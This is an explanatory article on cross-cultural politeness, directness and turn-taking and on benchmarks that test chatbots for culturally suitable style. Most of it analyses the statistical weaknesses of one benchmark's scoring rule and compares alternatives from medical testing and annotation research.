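# Politeness, directness and turn-taking across cultures in the evaluation of chatbots

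## How politeness, directness and turn-taking differ between cultures

Communities have different rules for how to ask for something, how to say no and how long to wait before speaking. A chatbot can therefore give a correct answer in a manner that one user finds pleasant and another finds rude, evasive or odd. Researchers who test chatbots for this borrow most of their concepts from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in particular situations.

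*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), a study of office e-mail that a language model translated from English into Japanese, gives an example of how directness differs. Asked "Will the report be ready by 5 p.m.?" when it will not be, an American employee might answer "No", while a Japanese employee might use a phrase that means "It is possible", which a Japanese colleague would hear as hesitation. Both replies mean roughly the same thing, but an American who reads the second in a literal translation will expect the report at five, and a Japanese supervisor may find the first brusque. Forms of address cause similar trouble. "Dear John" is ordinary friendliness in many American offices, but a Japanese recipient may take offence at a first name. These examples describe typical behaviour, and plenty of Americans and Japanese would respond differently.

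The two replies differ in linguistic style, which is how something is said (wording, grammar, tone) rather than what is said. Both employees perform a speech act, which is something done by speaking, such as requesting, refusing, apologising or complimenting. Both also put someone's face at risk. Face is the public self-image that people want others to respect in conversation, much as in the phrase "to lose face".

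### Face and the weight of a request

Later researchers mostly apply or attack the theory that Brown and Levinson set out in *Politeness* (1987). Brown and Levinson studied three unrelated languages in detail (Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in the Mexican state of Chiapas, and English) and argued that manners follow common human principles despite their visible variety. They took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divided it into positive face, the desire to be liked and approved of, and negative face, the desire to act freely without imposition.

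In this theory, many ordinary speech acts are "face-threatening acts" because they go against one of these wants. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it asks for time or effort. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, while an apology damages the speaker's own. Even an offer can be a threat, because accepting it may leave the hearer obliged to the speaker.

A speaker with such an act in mind has five options. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates four of them with a kitchen chore. From the least threatening to the most, they run as follows:

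1. Do not perform the act. The speaker says nothing and perhaps washes the dishes alone.
2. Go "off record", with a hint: "I wonder if we have any clean dishes." The speaker can still deny having asked.
3. Ask openly, with negative politeness, which respects the hearer's freedom: "Could you do the dishes?"
4. Ask openly, with positive politeness, which appeals to closeness: "How about washing the dishes for us?"
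5. Ask "baldly", with no softening: "Wash the dishes."

Positive politeness ranks as riskier than negative politeness because it presumes a closeness that the hearer may not feel. The safest option is not always the best one. The hearer may miss a hint, saying nothing leaves the request unmade, and people don't usually soften urgent warnings, such as one about an oncoming car.

To predict which option a speaker will choose, the theory adds up three quantities:

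W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the culture considers the act to be. The greater the weight, the further up the list the speaker should go.

As an invented example, suppose that each quantity runs from 1 to 5, and that a speaker asks baldly when the weight W is 3 or 4, uses positive politeness from 5 to 7, uses negative politeness from 8 to 11, gives a hint at 12 or 13, and says nothing above 13. An employee wants someone to read a draft by tomorrow, an imposition of 3. For a close colleague of equal rank, D and P are both 1, so W = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and the employee might say, "You're good at this, have a look at my draft?" For a department head whom the employee barely knows, D is 4 and P is 5, so W = 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The theory predicts a hint, perhaps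 a remark that the draft goes out tomorrow and still needs another pair of eyes.

If the same employee works where reading drafts is everyone's routine duty, R falls to 1 and the weights drop to 3 and 10. The employee now gives the colleague a bald "Read this by tomorrow" and asks the department head, "Could you possibly read this by tomorrow?" A universal theory can allow for cultural difference in this way because the formula stays the same while the values vary. This also makes the theory hard to refute, since a researcher who can choose a new R for each culture can fit many different observations.

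Another problem with adding the values is that different kinds of request can get the same total. A small favour from a stranger of equal rank (4 + 1 + 1) weighs 6, and so does a large favour from a close friend (1 + 1 + 4). The formula predicts the same strategy for both, though many people would phrase the two requests quite differently.

Song (2017), in *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, tested the formula statistically with people of American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds. The degree of imposition significantly affected how weighty the American and Latin American participants judged an act to be, but it had no significant effect for the East Asian participants. This casts some doubt on the theory's claim that its three quantities matter in every culture. However, an effect that misses statistical significance may still exist, and "East Asian" covers several languages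 with different systems of politeness.

### The objection from Japanese

Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, argued that negative face, the want to be left alone, does not explain how Japanese politeness works. In this view, Japanese speakers care much more about their position relative to others in the group, and about being accepted by them, than about having a private territory.

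One argument for this uses the sentence "Today is Saturday." A Japanese speaker has to choose a form of "is", and each form shows a different relationship to the listener, so no version is socially neutral. *Kyoo wa doyoobi da* is plain, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* is polite, and *kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu* is more deferential still. These forms are part of the system of honorifics, words or verb forms that mark respect or social distance. If politeness exists to repair threats to face, it is hard to explain why the speaker must make this choice in a sentence that threatens nobody.

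Matsumoto's other argument concerns *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, a formula that people use when they first meet. It means something like "please treat me favourably", which literally imposes on a stranger, but it is thoroughly polite. The linguist Sachiko Ide drew a related distinction between volition, where a speaker chooses a strategy to reach a goal, as in all five strategies, and discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), where a speaker observes the forms that rank and situation require.

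Defenders of the theory have answered both arguments. Usami applied the formula to the Saturday sentence. When the listener is a superior, P rises, so W rises, and the speaker picks a more polite form. This predicts the right verb, but it assumes that telling a superior the day of the week is a face-threatening act, which is the point in dispute. Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, makes this criticism despite defending much of the theory.

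Pizziconi uses grammar to explain the greeting better. The formula contains a humble verb construction that speakers reserve for acts that do not harm the other person. A student can use the construction to offer to write down the class's e-mail addresses for a teacher, but it sounds wrong in an offer to write an essay. The greeting also often begins with *doozo*, an adverb that normally marks an invitation or a favour to the hearer. Adding *doozo* before "open the window" makes the sentence mean "feel free to open it", whereas adding "excuse me" makes it a request. So the greeting is closer to a ritual compliment than to a demand, because it treats the stranger as someone important enough to grant favours. This fits the theory's category of positive politeness.

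Pizziconi also finds respect for territory in Japanese speech without honorifics, as when a speaker rephrases "you are overexcited" as a tentative negative question. On this account, cultures share the basic politeness devices but differ in what counts as losing or gaining face and in how openly people must attend to face.

Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, finds these replies insufficient and proposes "place" as a different basis, covering both the group one belongs to and the position where one stands. A university student may drop the polite suffix *-san* from a close friend's name when speaking to the friend, because the two belong to one group. In front of the friend's parents, the student should use *-san*, because the friend now belongs to the family and the student stands outside it. A higher form is not always more polite, however. Haugh describes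 new acquaintances who jokingly shift to a plainer level, creating a moment of shared membership that is also polite.

The dispute remains open. *A study of linguistic politeness in Japanese* used recent television dramas and concluded that face does apply to Japanese as a general principle, alongside rank, social norms and the immediate situation. However, scripted dialogue is better evidence of what audiences accept as normal than of what people say at home. On balance, the defenders have the stronger argument about the greeting, but the Saturday sentence is still evidence against them. This matters for chatbots because a program that writes Japanese must choose a level of respect even when it states a bare fact. A test that checks for politeness only in requests and refusals will miss that choice.

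### Three levels of directness

Directness is how openly an utterance states what the speaker wants or thinks. Many researchers measure the directness of requests with a scale from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper presented in 1989. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) used the scale to test language models in English and Korean, and they illustrate it with an example about a window.

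| Level | How the hearer recognises the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The wording itself states it | "Open the window." |
| Conventionally indirect | The wording is a customary way to ask, though it literally means something else | "Can you open the window?" |
| Non-conventionally indirect | The hearer infers it from the situation | "The air feels stuffy." |

Kim and colleagues split the last level further. "I wish we had some fresh air" is a strong hint because it mentions something close to the desired result and the hearer needs only one step of inference. "The air feels stuffy" requires two or more steps.

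A more direct request on this scale is not always less polite, even though the five strategies place hints among the least threatening options. Hints also leave the hearer to work out what the speaker wants, and to take the blame for missing it. Research on Japanese and Korean suggests that speakers show deference largely through forms that recognise rank, status and age, so a direct request can be polite when it comes in an honorific form. *Mado o akete kudasai*, "please open the window", is grammatically an imperative, but it is courteous because *kudasai* comes from a respectful verb. A test that treats every direct sentence as rude would therefore misjudge a good deal of polite Japanese and Korean.

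### Labels for whole cultures

Studies often use broad descriptions of national culture to predict which users want directness. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall distinguished high-context communication, in which much of the meaning comes from the situation and shared knowledge, from low-context communication, in which most of it is put into words. Hall counted Japanese, Arab and southern European cultures as high-context, and German, Scandinavian and American cultures as low-context. Persian *taarof*, a ritual courtesy in which an offer or refusal may not be meant literally, is a common example of high-context communication.

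The evidence for this ranking is thin. Peter Cardon, in a 2008 review of research that used the model, called it "unsubstantiated and underdeveloped" and noted that Hall never explained how he placed the countries. Some work after Hall's did find differences in the direction he expected. Donghoon Kim, Yigang Pan and Heung Soo Park surveyed American, Chinese and Korean managers in 1998 and reported differences on 15 of 16 questions. However, three of those differences were statistically significant only by a lenient threshold, and the questions covered matters such as responsibility and attitudes to new situations as well as communication. The answers don't show how a Korean manager phrases a refusal. Hall also observed that Japanese life includes both high-context and low-context situations, which a single label for the whole country tends to obscure.

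Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries on dimensions that include power distance (how far people accept that power is unequally shared) and individualism (how far they put personal goals and independence ahead of the group). The original scores came from surveys of IBM employees in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In 2002, Brendan McSweeney objected that one company's staff cannot represent a nation, that some countries had very few respondents, and that Hofstede assumed a uniform national culture before measuring one. Even sound averages would be a poor guide to individuals, as Hofstede himself warned.

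Other surveys do not reliably show the expected contrasts either. Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier pooled the research on individualism in 2002 and found that European Americans were no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, although they did differ greatly from Chinese participants.

These labels can become part of an experiment's prompts. Tenzer and colleagues describe Japanese business culture as high-context, collectivist and high in power distance. They include the same description in one of their translation prompts, adding that communication is therefore often indirect, so the model receives the generalisation as an instruction. They do, however, separate values from language. A model might endorse hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt e-mail to a superior, so the e-mail is better evidence of its style.

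### Turns, tests and stand-ins for culture

In spoken conversation, timing matters as well as wording. A turn is the stretch of talk that one person produces before another takes over. During a turn, the listener may produce backchannels, short signals such as "mm" that show listening without taking the turn. Japanese *hai*, which dictionaries translate as "yes", is often used this way, and a foreigner can mistake it for agreement. Pauses can also be misread. A listener used to quick replies may treat a pause as an invitation to speak, while the person who paused to think feels interrupted. Researchers have timed such gaps in many languages, and a voice system needs a rule for how long a silence must last before it answers.

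Researchers compare chatbots in these areas using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The benchmark from Kim and colleagues has 102 items, 57 in Korean and 45 in English. Each shows a picture of a situation and an indirect request, and the model picks the speaker's intention from four options. Google's Gemini 3 did best of the eight models, with 93% correct in English and 88% in Korean. Averaged over all eight, accuracy in English was still 85% on strong hints but fell to 45% on mild ones. In Korean it fell earlier, from 77% on conventional requests to 58% on strong hints. The Korean and English items show different scenes, which may explain part of that contrast. The average also includes two small models, LLaVA and KoLLaVA, that did poorly in both languages.

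Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but when a chatbot writes its own reply, someone has to decide whether the manner suits the situation. Human raters from each culture are slow and expensive to recruit, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Its scores may favor a particular manner, such as explicit and cheerful answers, so they need checking against scores from people in the culture in question.

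Almost all of these studies use country or language as a proxy for culture, for practical reasons. Culture is hard to record directly, but researchers can ask for nationality in a survey, identify the language of a prompt, and look up published scores such as Hofstede's by country. Kim and colleagues recruited Korean speakers living in Korea and English speakers living in the United States, and labelled the culture of the English-language scenes "Western/English". But English is also a language of daily business in India, Nigeria and Singapore, where habits of address and refusal need not match American ones. Research on a single country may also describe only some of its speakers. Pizziconi points out that the long debate over Japanese politeness concerns the standard variety, which is based on Tokyo speech.

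## Choosing among replies that differ only in style

To test whether a model knows which style suits a culture, researchers can write several replies that mean the same thing, ask people from that culture to pick the best one, and check whether the model picks the same one. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind. The benchmark is small, and the way it handles disagreement between raters makes its scores hard to interpret. Other tests that ask people to choose between styles will have the same problem, since people from one country rarely all prefer the same reply.

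### Forty-eight conversations

With advice from four professors of cultural psychology, behavioural science and communication, Havaldar and colleagues chose six kinds of situation in which the best reply should differ between cultures. They gave each situation one axis of style.

| Style axis | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Directness to indirectness | A neighbour reports storm damage to a shared roof |
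| Politeness to rudeness | A boss criticises an employee's slides |
| Insistence to yielding | A grandparent offers a child some apple pie |
| Gratitude to expectation | One friend asks another to pick up groceries |
| Pride to shame | A parent tells a child about a career setback |
| Self-disclosure to secrecy | A husband answers his wife's question about work |

The researchers then combined the six situations with eight relationships: husband and wife, parent and child, grandparent and grandchild, boss and employee, coworkers, friends, neighbours, and strangers. This gave 48 combinations, with one conversation for each. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a scenario for each conversation, an opening line, and then five replies running from one end of the axis to the other. The researchers checked all 240 replies and edited about 30 that sounded unnatural.

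In the roof conversation, one neighbour asks, "Hey, did you notice anything odd about the roof after the storm?" The other can answer in five ways:

| No. | Reply | Manner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Our shared roof was damaged by last night's storm." | Plain statement |
| 2 | "The storm wrecked our roof along the boundary last night." | Plain statement with a stronger verb |
| 3 | "It appears that last night's storm damaged our shared roof." | One hedge |
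| 4 | "It seems the storm may have affected our roof." | Two hedges and a weaker verb |
| 5 | "I'm not certain, but I've heard our roof might be affected." | Hearsay |

The replies are unevenly spaced, with replies 1 and 2 about equally direct and reply 5 far from reply 3. The content also changes slightly, because the speaker of reply 5 claims only to have heard about the damage. It changes more on the axis from self-disclosure to secrecy, where the husband is "really scared about our future" at one end and tells his wife that "there's nothing serious going on" at the other. These replies give different information, which seems hard to avoid on an axis about how much to reveal. The premise that only style varies holds better for politeness and gratitude than for secrecy.

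Havaldar and colleagues asked 24 raters to pick, for each conversation, the reply that best fitted the culture they grew up in. Three raters came from each of America, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria. Eight of the 24 were volunteers at the researchers' university, and the other sixteen came from Prolific, an online service for recruiting study participants. The task took 42 minutes on average, a little under a minute per conversation.

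Some of the resulting patterns, such as a Dutch preference for directness, match older research. The Indian raters favoured more gratitude at work than in the family, where they leaned towards simply expecting help. The Nigerian raters favoured insistence when offering food in every kind of relationship. Each country had three raters, so these preferences are better read as hypotheses than as findings about India or Nigeria.

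### Three criteria and one number

Havaldar and colleagues propose three criteria that a benchmark for cultural conversation should meet:

- Conversational framing: the test should have the model interpret and respond to cultural context in natural dialogue, since users seldom ask chatbots multiple-choice questions about customs.
- Stylistic sensitivity: the test should show whether a model changes its style to suit a culture while the content stays the same.
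- Subjective correctness: the test should accept a range of suitable replies, since members of one culture disagree.

Only subjective correctness enters the calculation of the score. Conversational framing is a matter of design, and the benchmark achieves it only partly. The items are dialogues, but the prompt casts the model as an expert in intercultural communication, names a country, and lists five numbered replies, from which the model picks one by returning a single digit. This is still a multiple-choice question, and it tests whether a model recognises a suitable style, which is easier than producing one.

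The five replies were written with stylistic sensitivity in mind, but no score measures it. The benchmark counts correct answers for each country separately and does not check whether a model that picked reply 2 for the Netherlands picked a different reply for Japan.

### From three ratings to an accepted range

The accepted range is the band of style scores that the test counts as right for one culture in one situation. Havaldar and colleagues number the replies from 1 to 5, take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (a measure of spread) of a country's three ratings, and compute:

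accepted range = μ ± 0.674σ

The 0.674 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which half of all values lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean. The range therefore estimates where the middle half of the culture's preferences lie. To compare it with a model's whole-number answer, the researchers round both ends to the nearest whole number. A range from 1.25 to 2.67 becomes 1 to 3, so replies 1, 2 and 3 all count as correct.

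Three invented sets of ratings show how the rule behaves:

| Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Range before rounding | Accepted replies | Success rate of a random guess | Raters whose own choice counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 to 2.00 | 2 | 20% | 3 of 3 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.90 to 4.10 | 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 1 of 3 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 2.33 | 1.89 | 1.06 to 3.60 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% | 2 of 3 |

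(There are two common formulas for the standard deviation, one dividing by the number of ratings and the other by one less. The table uses the first, but both give the same accepted replies here.)

When the raters agree completely, only one reply counts as right, so a random guess succeeds a fifth of the time. When they pick replies 1, 3 and 5, three replies count as right, but two of the three raters' own choices count as wrong, so a random guess does better than the raters. When they pick 1, 1 and 5, the rule accepts replies 2, 3 and 4, which nobody chose, but rejects reply 5, which one rater picked.

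The more a country's raters disagree, the easier it is to score well on that country. This is partly reasonable, because scoring should be more lenient where a culture has no settled preference. But it means a raw accuracy of 60% can be a good result for one country and no better than chance for another.

The rule also depends heavily on luck when there are only three raters. If a population splits evenly between replies 2 and 3, three people drawn from it will all choose the same reply a quarter of the time, and the test will then reject a reply that half the population prefers.

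Each rater names one favourite, and the rule uses how far the favourites differ to estimate how much variety the culture tolerates. But a rater's favourite doesn't show which other replies they would accept. Three raters might all prefer reply 2 and find replies 1 and 3 perfectly acceptable, or each might prefer a different reply and find the others' favourites offensive. Asking raters to mark every reply they would accept would meet the criterion of subjective correctness more directly.

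### What the five models scored

Havaldar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all of which now have successors.

| Country | Average accuracy | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| America | 64.2% | 56.3% | 70.8% |
| Netherlands | 63.8% | 56.3% | 72.9% |
| Nigeria | 58.8% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| China | 55.8% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
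| Mexico | 55.8% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Japan | 52.1% | 45.8% | 60.4% |
| Korea | 52.1% | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| India | 49.2% | 43.8% | 54.2% |

The paper gives averages of 55.43% for China and 52.88% for Korea, but the five scores in each column average 55.83% and 52.08%, the figures used here. With these corrections, China is level with Mexico and Korea is level with Japan. They don't affect the paper's main conclusion that models do best on Western norms.

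That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. Each model's score for a country rests on 48 answers. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a score, is √(p(1 − p)/48), where p is the accuracy. It is about 7 percentage points for every score in the table, so a score of 56% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 70%. Most differences between two models on one country, or between two countries for one model, are small enough that chance could explain them.

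The country averages are somewhat more reliable because they pool five models. But the models all answered the same 48 questions, so pooling helps less if they tend to miss the same ones. The standard error of an average is between 3 and 7 points, so the 15-point gap between America and India is between one and a half and a little over three times its own standard error. The gap may well be real, but this calculation accounts only for chance in which conversations the benchmark contains, not in which three people represented each country.

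The guessing rate is a bigger obstacle, because Havaldar and colleagues don't report it. If the three raters for a country had picked their replies at random, a model that also guessed would score about 53%. I calculated this by applying the accepted-range rule to all 125 possible combinations of three ratings. (With the other formula for the standard deviation, it would be 55%.) The five models averaged 56% over all eight countries. Real raters presumably agree far more than random ones, so the true guessing rate is probably lower and the models probably do know something, but the accuracies alone don't show how much.

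Differences in how often raters agree could even reverse the ranking of countries. Suppose guessing succeeds 30% of the time for India and 55% for America. A standard correction for chance divides the model's lead over guessing by the largest lead it could have had. India's 49% becomes (49 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 27% of the possible lead, and America's 64% becomes (64 − 55)/(100 − 55), or 20%. These guessing rates are invented, and the true ones might have the opposite effect. All three American raters were volunteers at one university, so they may have agreed unusually often. That would have made it harder to score well for America, and the models' lead there would be more impressive than it looks.

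### A model that always picks the middle

Accuracy has another weakness as a measure of stylistic sensitivity, because a model can score well without adapting to anyone. Suppose raters in three invented countries judge the same conversation. They choose replies 1, 2 and 3 in country A, 2, 3 and 4 in country B, and 3, 4 and 5 in country C, so the accepted replies are 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5 respectively. Reply 3 is correct in all three countries, so a model that always picks it gets full marks, as does a model that shifts its style to suit each country.

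The middle reply is generally a strong choice because the accepted range tends to include the middle whenever raters disagree. If the raters had chosen at random, as in the extreme case above, a model that always answered 3 would score 82%. None of the five models reached that figure for any country. Always answering 3 would probably score lower on the actual benchmark, since the real ratings are less scattered and may cluster away from the middle, but that score should still be reported alongside the published results. Havaldar and colleagues released their data and code, which should make it easy to calculate.

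The prompt numbers the replies from 1 to 5, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling them. If the replies stayed in order, a model that tends to choose the third option in any list would appear to prefer a moderate style.

A score for stylistic sensitivity would have to look at how a model's choices move between countries. The following one is an illustration and no part of the benchmark. For each conversation, let x be the model's choice for a country and m the mean of that country's ratings. Let x̄ and m̄ be the averages of x and m over all countries for the same conversation. Then:

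S = Σ(x − x̄)(m − m̄) / Σ(m − m̄)²

with the sums running over all countries and conversations. S is the slope of a line that predicts the model's shifts in style from the raters' shifts. It is 0 when the model never adapts, 1 when the model moves as far as the raters do, and negative when it moves the wrong way. In the three invented countries, the mean ratings are 2, 3 and 4, and three models with identical accuracy come apart:

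| Model | Choice for A | Choice for B | Choice for C | Accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Adapts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 100% | 1 |
| Exaggerates | 1 | 3 | 5 | 100% | 2 |

The last row matters because a model that has learned stereotypes may exaggerate the differences between cultures. S could not replace accuracy, since a model that is one step too blunt for every country can still score a perfect 1. S also needs more than three raters, because random error in the mean ratings inflates the differences between countries and pulls S towards zero even for a model that adapts perfectly.

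In a script concordance test, used in medical education, a trainee doctor reads a case, learns a new fact, and marks on a scale from −2 to +2 how the fact changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. Experts disagree about such judgements, so the answer key comes from a panel. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reanalysed one such test in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* and found that a trainee who chose the midpoint every time would have scored higher than most of the people who took it.

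That test had a panel of only eight experts. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise on three tests with panels of 16 to 42. Always choosing the midpoint earned between 52 and 53 points out of 100 on each test, compared with 36 to 43 for random guessing and 59 to 68 for the average examinee. So larger panels reduced the benefit of this strategy but didn't eliminate it. On the radiation oncology test, the strategy matched the medical students' average score.

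Lubarsky and colleagues removed questions whose most popular answer among the experts was the midpoint. Once such questions made up less than 7% of the oncology test, always choosing the midpoint scored more than two standard deviations below the average, a common threshold for failing. But the test then rarely covers facts that change nothing. A style benchmark that removed such questions would have a similar problem, because people sometimes want a neutral reply.

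### Other ways to score against raters who disagree

Script concordance tests are usually scored by dividing the number of experts who chose an answer by the number who chose the most popular one, so less popular answers get partial credit. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing them, gives the example of a panel of 18 in which fifteen choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. An examinee gets 1 point for answering −2, 2/15 (0.13) for −1 and 1/15 (about 0.07) for 0. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* lists this rule alongside others that deduct credit for each step away from the panel's most popular answer or from its mean.

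Applied to the style ratings 1, 1 and 5, the rules reward quite different replies:

| Rule | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Average for a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Distance to the mean | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Distance to the most popular reply | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Share relative to the most popular reply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
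| Plain share of raters | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Distance to the mean gives the most credit to reply 2, a middle-ground reply that no rater picked. The two rules based on shares give credit only to replies that at least one rater picked, so reply 2 gets no credit under them.

Another advantage of the plain share is that a random guess earns 0.20 on average on every item, however much the raters disagree, because the shares of the five replies always add up to 1. The best possible score does change with disagreement, from 1 for ratings of 2, 2, 2 to 0.33 for 1, 3, 5. Dividing by the most popular reply's share raises the best score back to 1, but the average score of a random guess for 1, 3, 5 then rises to 0.60, as it does under the accepted range. Whichever rule a benchmark uses, readers need both the random-guess score and the best possible score to interpret a model's result.

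#### Matching the whole distribution

Another approach is to have the model reproduce the raters' disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition for systems that do this with ratings of sarcasm, irony and similar matters. In one example, someone walks into a room, Steve says "hi!" and the person answers "hi". Four raters scored the answer's sarcasm as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. The correct output is the share of raters who chose each score, which is 50% for 1, 25% each for 2 and 3, and 0% for the rest.

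Scoring such an output requires a distance between two distributions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares two common ones. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result, which treats every wrong answer alike. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a near miss costs less than a distant one. That suits a scale of style, where reply 2 is closer to reply 1 than reply 5 is. For five replies it is:

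W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

where F(k) is the share of raters who chose reply k or lower and G(k) is the same share for the model. A lower W is better. To get a distribution from a chatbot, researchers can put the same question to it repeatedly. *AcuityBench* (2026), a medical benchmark on how urgently patients need care, does so five times per case.

With ratings of 1, 1 and 5, the raters' cumulative share is 0.67 at each of the four steps. A model that always picks reply 3 has cumulative shares of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so W = 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 2.00. Always picking reply 1 gives 1.33, and picking reply 1 three times and reply 5 twice gives 0.27. Lower is better, so always picking reply 3 scores worst of the three, even though reply 3 is fully correct under the accepted range.

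Matching the distribution of preferences in a culture is a good test of whether a model captures the divisions within it, but a strange target for a chatbot's behaviour. If two users in three prefer bluntness, a chatbot that is blunt to a random two-thirds of users and evasive to the rest would match the distribution perfectly. It would still annoy a large share of its users, because someone who dislikes bluntness needs a gentle reply every time.

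Leonardelli and colleagues therefore ran a second task, in which systems predicted how each individual rater would answer. The winning system used a language model that was shown examples of the rater's earlier answers. Its makers found that these examples greatly improved its predictions, while information such as age and gender had a negligible effect. Another team, with a smaller model, did find nationality and ethnicity useful. All the raters in the final test had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well either approach would work for a new user. Still, the winning system's results suggest that a few examples of a person's preferences may be a better guide to the style they like than their country is.

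#### Rating every reply, or weighting the raters

Raters can also score each reply separately instead of naming a favourite. They can then give high marks to several answers, which records tolerance directly. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) reports 29,214 such ratings of chatbot answers to Arabic questions, many of them about religion, gender and family. Three native speakers scored each answer from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. Two raters' scores for the same answer were within one point of each other 74% of the time, and each rater's scores correlated at 0.66 with the average of the other two (1 would be perfect agreement). On the most contested questions, some raters gave a 1 and others a 5, with coherent reasons on both sides. The benchmark averages the three scores, which turns such a split into a middling score of about 3. Much of this disagreement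 concerns values, so raters might agree more, or less, about style.

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, estimates a shared answer from many people's responses and gives more weight to those who usually agree with the group, as described in *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applied it to language models. If three people rate a reply 1, 1 and 5, the third rating would count for less if that rater often disagreed with the others. This makes sense when a culture has one answer and some members know it better than others. It fits badly with subjective correctness, under which the third rater may have different but equally legitimate tastes.

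### Language, raters and later work

Most of these refinements need more people than Havaldar and colleagues had. They acknowledge that three raters per country is few, and say they were limited by who was available on Prolific. Lubarsky and colleagues report earlier findings that a high-stakes script concordance test needs at least 15 panel members for reliable scores, and that reliability suffers badly below 10. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated that, depending on the statistical method, reliable comparisons between models would need 9 to 20 raters per item for a dataset on toxic language and 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations.

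Even a small panel is more useful when the individual votes are public. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know that a norm belongs to one culture rather than to people in general, includes all three votes on each of its 3,323 norms and labels that reflect the split. The raters split on only 85 norms, but they were confirming or rejecting a label that the researchers had already assigned, and the published set excludes norms that fewer than two of the three confirmed. The low number therefore doesn't show that people easily agree on cultural questions. Individual answers also let researchers estimate how much a result depends on which people were asked. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for survey data by redrawing the human answers at random 1,000 times and recalculating the distance to the model each time. With only three raters, this method would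 mostly show that the results are very uncertain.

The other main limit that Havaldar and colleagues state is that all 48 conversations are in English. They chose English because it was the only language they could check and edit, and because many people around the world use chatbots in English. The English replies lack the honorifics that make up much of politeness in Japanese and Korean. A Japanese rater judging how a boss should speak to an employee must therefore do so without the verb forms that would normally show the relationship between the two. The results describe which English sentences people from eight countries prefer, and the same people may prefer something different in their own languages.

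*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) cites the benchmark, but as of December 2026 no known study has rerun it with newer models, larger panels or other languages.

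## Tests in which the model writes the reply

In a choice test, the model only has to pick the suitable reply from a list. A chatbot has to write the reply itself, and it may fall back on its default style, which is how it answers when nothing tells it to adapt. For example, a model that picks "refuse the tea at first" from a list of Iranian customs may still accept the tea at once when it has no list.

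### Recognising a style and writing in it

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs*, tested how well 18 models could recognize and write film titles and advertising slogans for Hong Kong and mainland China. *Sleepless in Seattle*, for instance, became "Sleepless Night in Seattle" on the mainland and "The Sky of Destiny" in Hong Kong. In the recognition test, a model read a title or slogan with some background and named the place it came from. In the writing test, the model wrote a new one for a given place, and a program classified the result by the place it resembled.

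| | Film titles | Slogans |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, two human participants | 90% | 93% |
| Recognition, average of 18 models | 65% | 75% |
| Writing, average of 18 models | 73% | 58% |

The models were better at recognising slogans than titles, but worse at writing them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to length, since a five-character title offers few clues to its origin but is easy to imitate. Some models were also much better at one task than the other. Gemma-3-12B identified only 8% of the Hong Kong titles, because it labelled nearly everything as mainland, yet 80% of the titles it wrote for Hong Kong passed. Qwen2.5-32B was the best model at recognising slogans, but only 49% of those it wrote for Hong Kong passed.

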